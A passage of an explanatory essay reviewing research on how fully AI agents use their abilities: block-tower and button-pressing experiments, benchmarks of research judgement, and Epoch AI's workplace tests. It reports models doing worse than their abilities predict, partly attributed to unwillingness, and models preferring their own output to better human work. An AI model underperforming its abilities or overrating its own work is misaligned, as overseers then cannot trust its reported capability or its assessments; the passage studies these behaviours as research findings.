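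Everitt and colleagues treat the shortfall as unwillingness. They checked whether the length of the text caused it and found that it didn't. They also found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at the tower task when told to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. This suggests that motivation has some effect, but even with encouragement the model did much worse than its abilities predicted. Developers may also have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly. If a model stops measuring early for that reason, it is pursuing a goal of its own, and the shortfall shouldn't count against its power. The shortfall does count if the model stops because it underestimates how much another measurement would help.

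The method assumes that models use their abilities more fully on the parts of a task than on the whole. If a model also underuses its abilities when estimating a single block, the predicted result is too low and the model's goal-directedness score is too high. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out runs that the models didn't finish, and they couldn't test reasoning models systematically because these models often made up the environment's replies. But the models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly general about each model.

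### Calculating the best choice and not making it

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, study the step from judgement to action. Their agent can press 50 times, choosing each time from several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own unknown average, so the agent has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard algorithm, UCB, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has pressed it, then presses the button with the highest score.

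Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, a medium-sized model from Google, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model correctly calculated which button to press in 87% of cases, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. It more often pressed the button with the highest score among those it had already tried, which they call the greedy choice. The rate of greedy choices was 58% according to their results section and 64% according to their introduction.

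By these definitions, the right button and the greedy one can differ only while some buttons are untried, so the model's main failure was not trying new buttons. In separate runs with ten buttons, it tried an average of only 6.5 of them in 50 presses, and about a quarter of them when it couldn't write out its reasoning first. When it was made to try every button at the start, it did almost as well as UCB. This suggests that the model chooses well once it has the evidence but is bad at gathering it.

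The model calculated the scores because its instructions required it, which doesn't show that it judged the highest-scoring button best. Someone can likewise work out what an astrologer would recommend without intending to follow the advice. The model may therefore differ from the man who thinks a red sweet would be nice but can't reach for it. To tell whether the link between its judgement and action is broken, one would need other evidence of what it expects from each button, such as its internal activity or its bets.

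Whatever the cause, training can change this behaviour. Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 model by reinforcement learning on its own written reasoning, after which it tried more of the buttons. It tried still more when training included an extra reward for pressing untried buttons. They tested only small and medium-sized models, so the percentages may be quite different for the much larger models of 2026.

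### Judging research

Unlike the tasks in the experiments with blocks and buttons, many important judgements have no correct answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to test defences against new attacks. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

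Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the models that Baig and colleagues tested, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. The others all scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers' own judgements were also noisy, as they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and the selection of clear cases.

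#### Faulty evaluation or faulty prediction?

TASTE technically tests prediction, because a model has to pick the proposal that researchers will prefer. But the researchers had to predict whether each project would work and judge how much its results would matter, and a model's prediction or value judgement could differ from theirs.

Some of the errors look like faulty evaluation. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A score that far below chance suggests that it was consistently applying the wrong standard. When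 Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

Other errors have different sources. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests that limited search caused some of its errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The order affects neither a project's chance of success nor the value of its results, so this is a fault in how the models compare proposals.

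One could isolate prediction by asking models about a project's method but not its importance. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,099 machine-learning proposals for this purpose, labelled with peer reviewers' soundness scores.

Models do much better when the research problem is fixed and answers can be checked against results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them. A second AI system, the same for every model, writes the code, so that differences in coding ability don't affect the result. Over eight problems, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human experts: it needed less than half as much computing to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

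Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar contrast in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Models may be better at finding a means to a given end than at judging which ends are worth pursuing. However, choosing a question also requires predicting what a study would find. A model that designs experiments for TasteVal can correct its predictions as results come in, but the model in TASTE gets no such feedback, so the contrast could be due to prediction rather than value judgement.

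#### Judging one's own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday tasks, such as planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave the two best models an average score of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, much as Gemma 2 kept to the buttons it had already tried. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

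This preference could come from evaluation, if a model gives too much weight to features of its own writing. It could also come from prediction or search, because a model that overlooks a mistake while writing will probably overlook it again while judging. Pointing out the mistake and asking again could help distinguish these causes. If the model then prefers the human's work, it had failed to notice the mistake or foresee its consequences. If it acknowledges the mistake but still prefers its own work, the fault is more likely to be in its evaluation, at least by Epoch's standards.

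### All the components on one agent

None of these experiments measures every component for the same agent on the same tasks. Everitt and colleagues come closest. They score a model's estimates, its search for arrangements, its evaluation of them and its ability to carry out a plan, and compare these with its success at the whole task. But they don't vary what the model can physically do, or test whether it has false beliefs about how the environment works. They also assign only a few similar goals, so the results are a narrow basis for judging power.

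Their block task would be a good place to try the four-stage measure. A tester could calculate the best tower possible when the heights are known, then the best average result possible with a limited number of noisy measurements. To find the model-limited value, the tester could ask the agent to estimate the measurements' accuracy and have a program find the best policy given that estimate. The tester could then give the agent this policy and see whether it can carry the policy out. The tester could repeat this with other goals, such as building the shortest tower, and with some of the agent's actions unavailable.

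The hardest part would be measuring the agent's beliefs without changing them. Everitt and colleagues' models measured each block more carefully when asked for its height than when they needed the height to build a tower. If the tester asked for the heights first, the agent would therefore form more accurate beliefs than it normally acts on, and the tester would mistake errors caused by the agent's careless measurements for errors in its evaluation. The tester could instead wait until the agent has committed to a tower, then ask how high it thinks each block is without allowing any more measurements.
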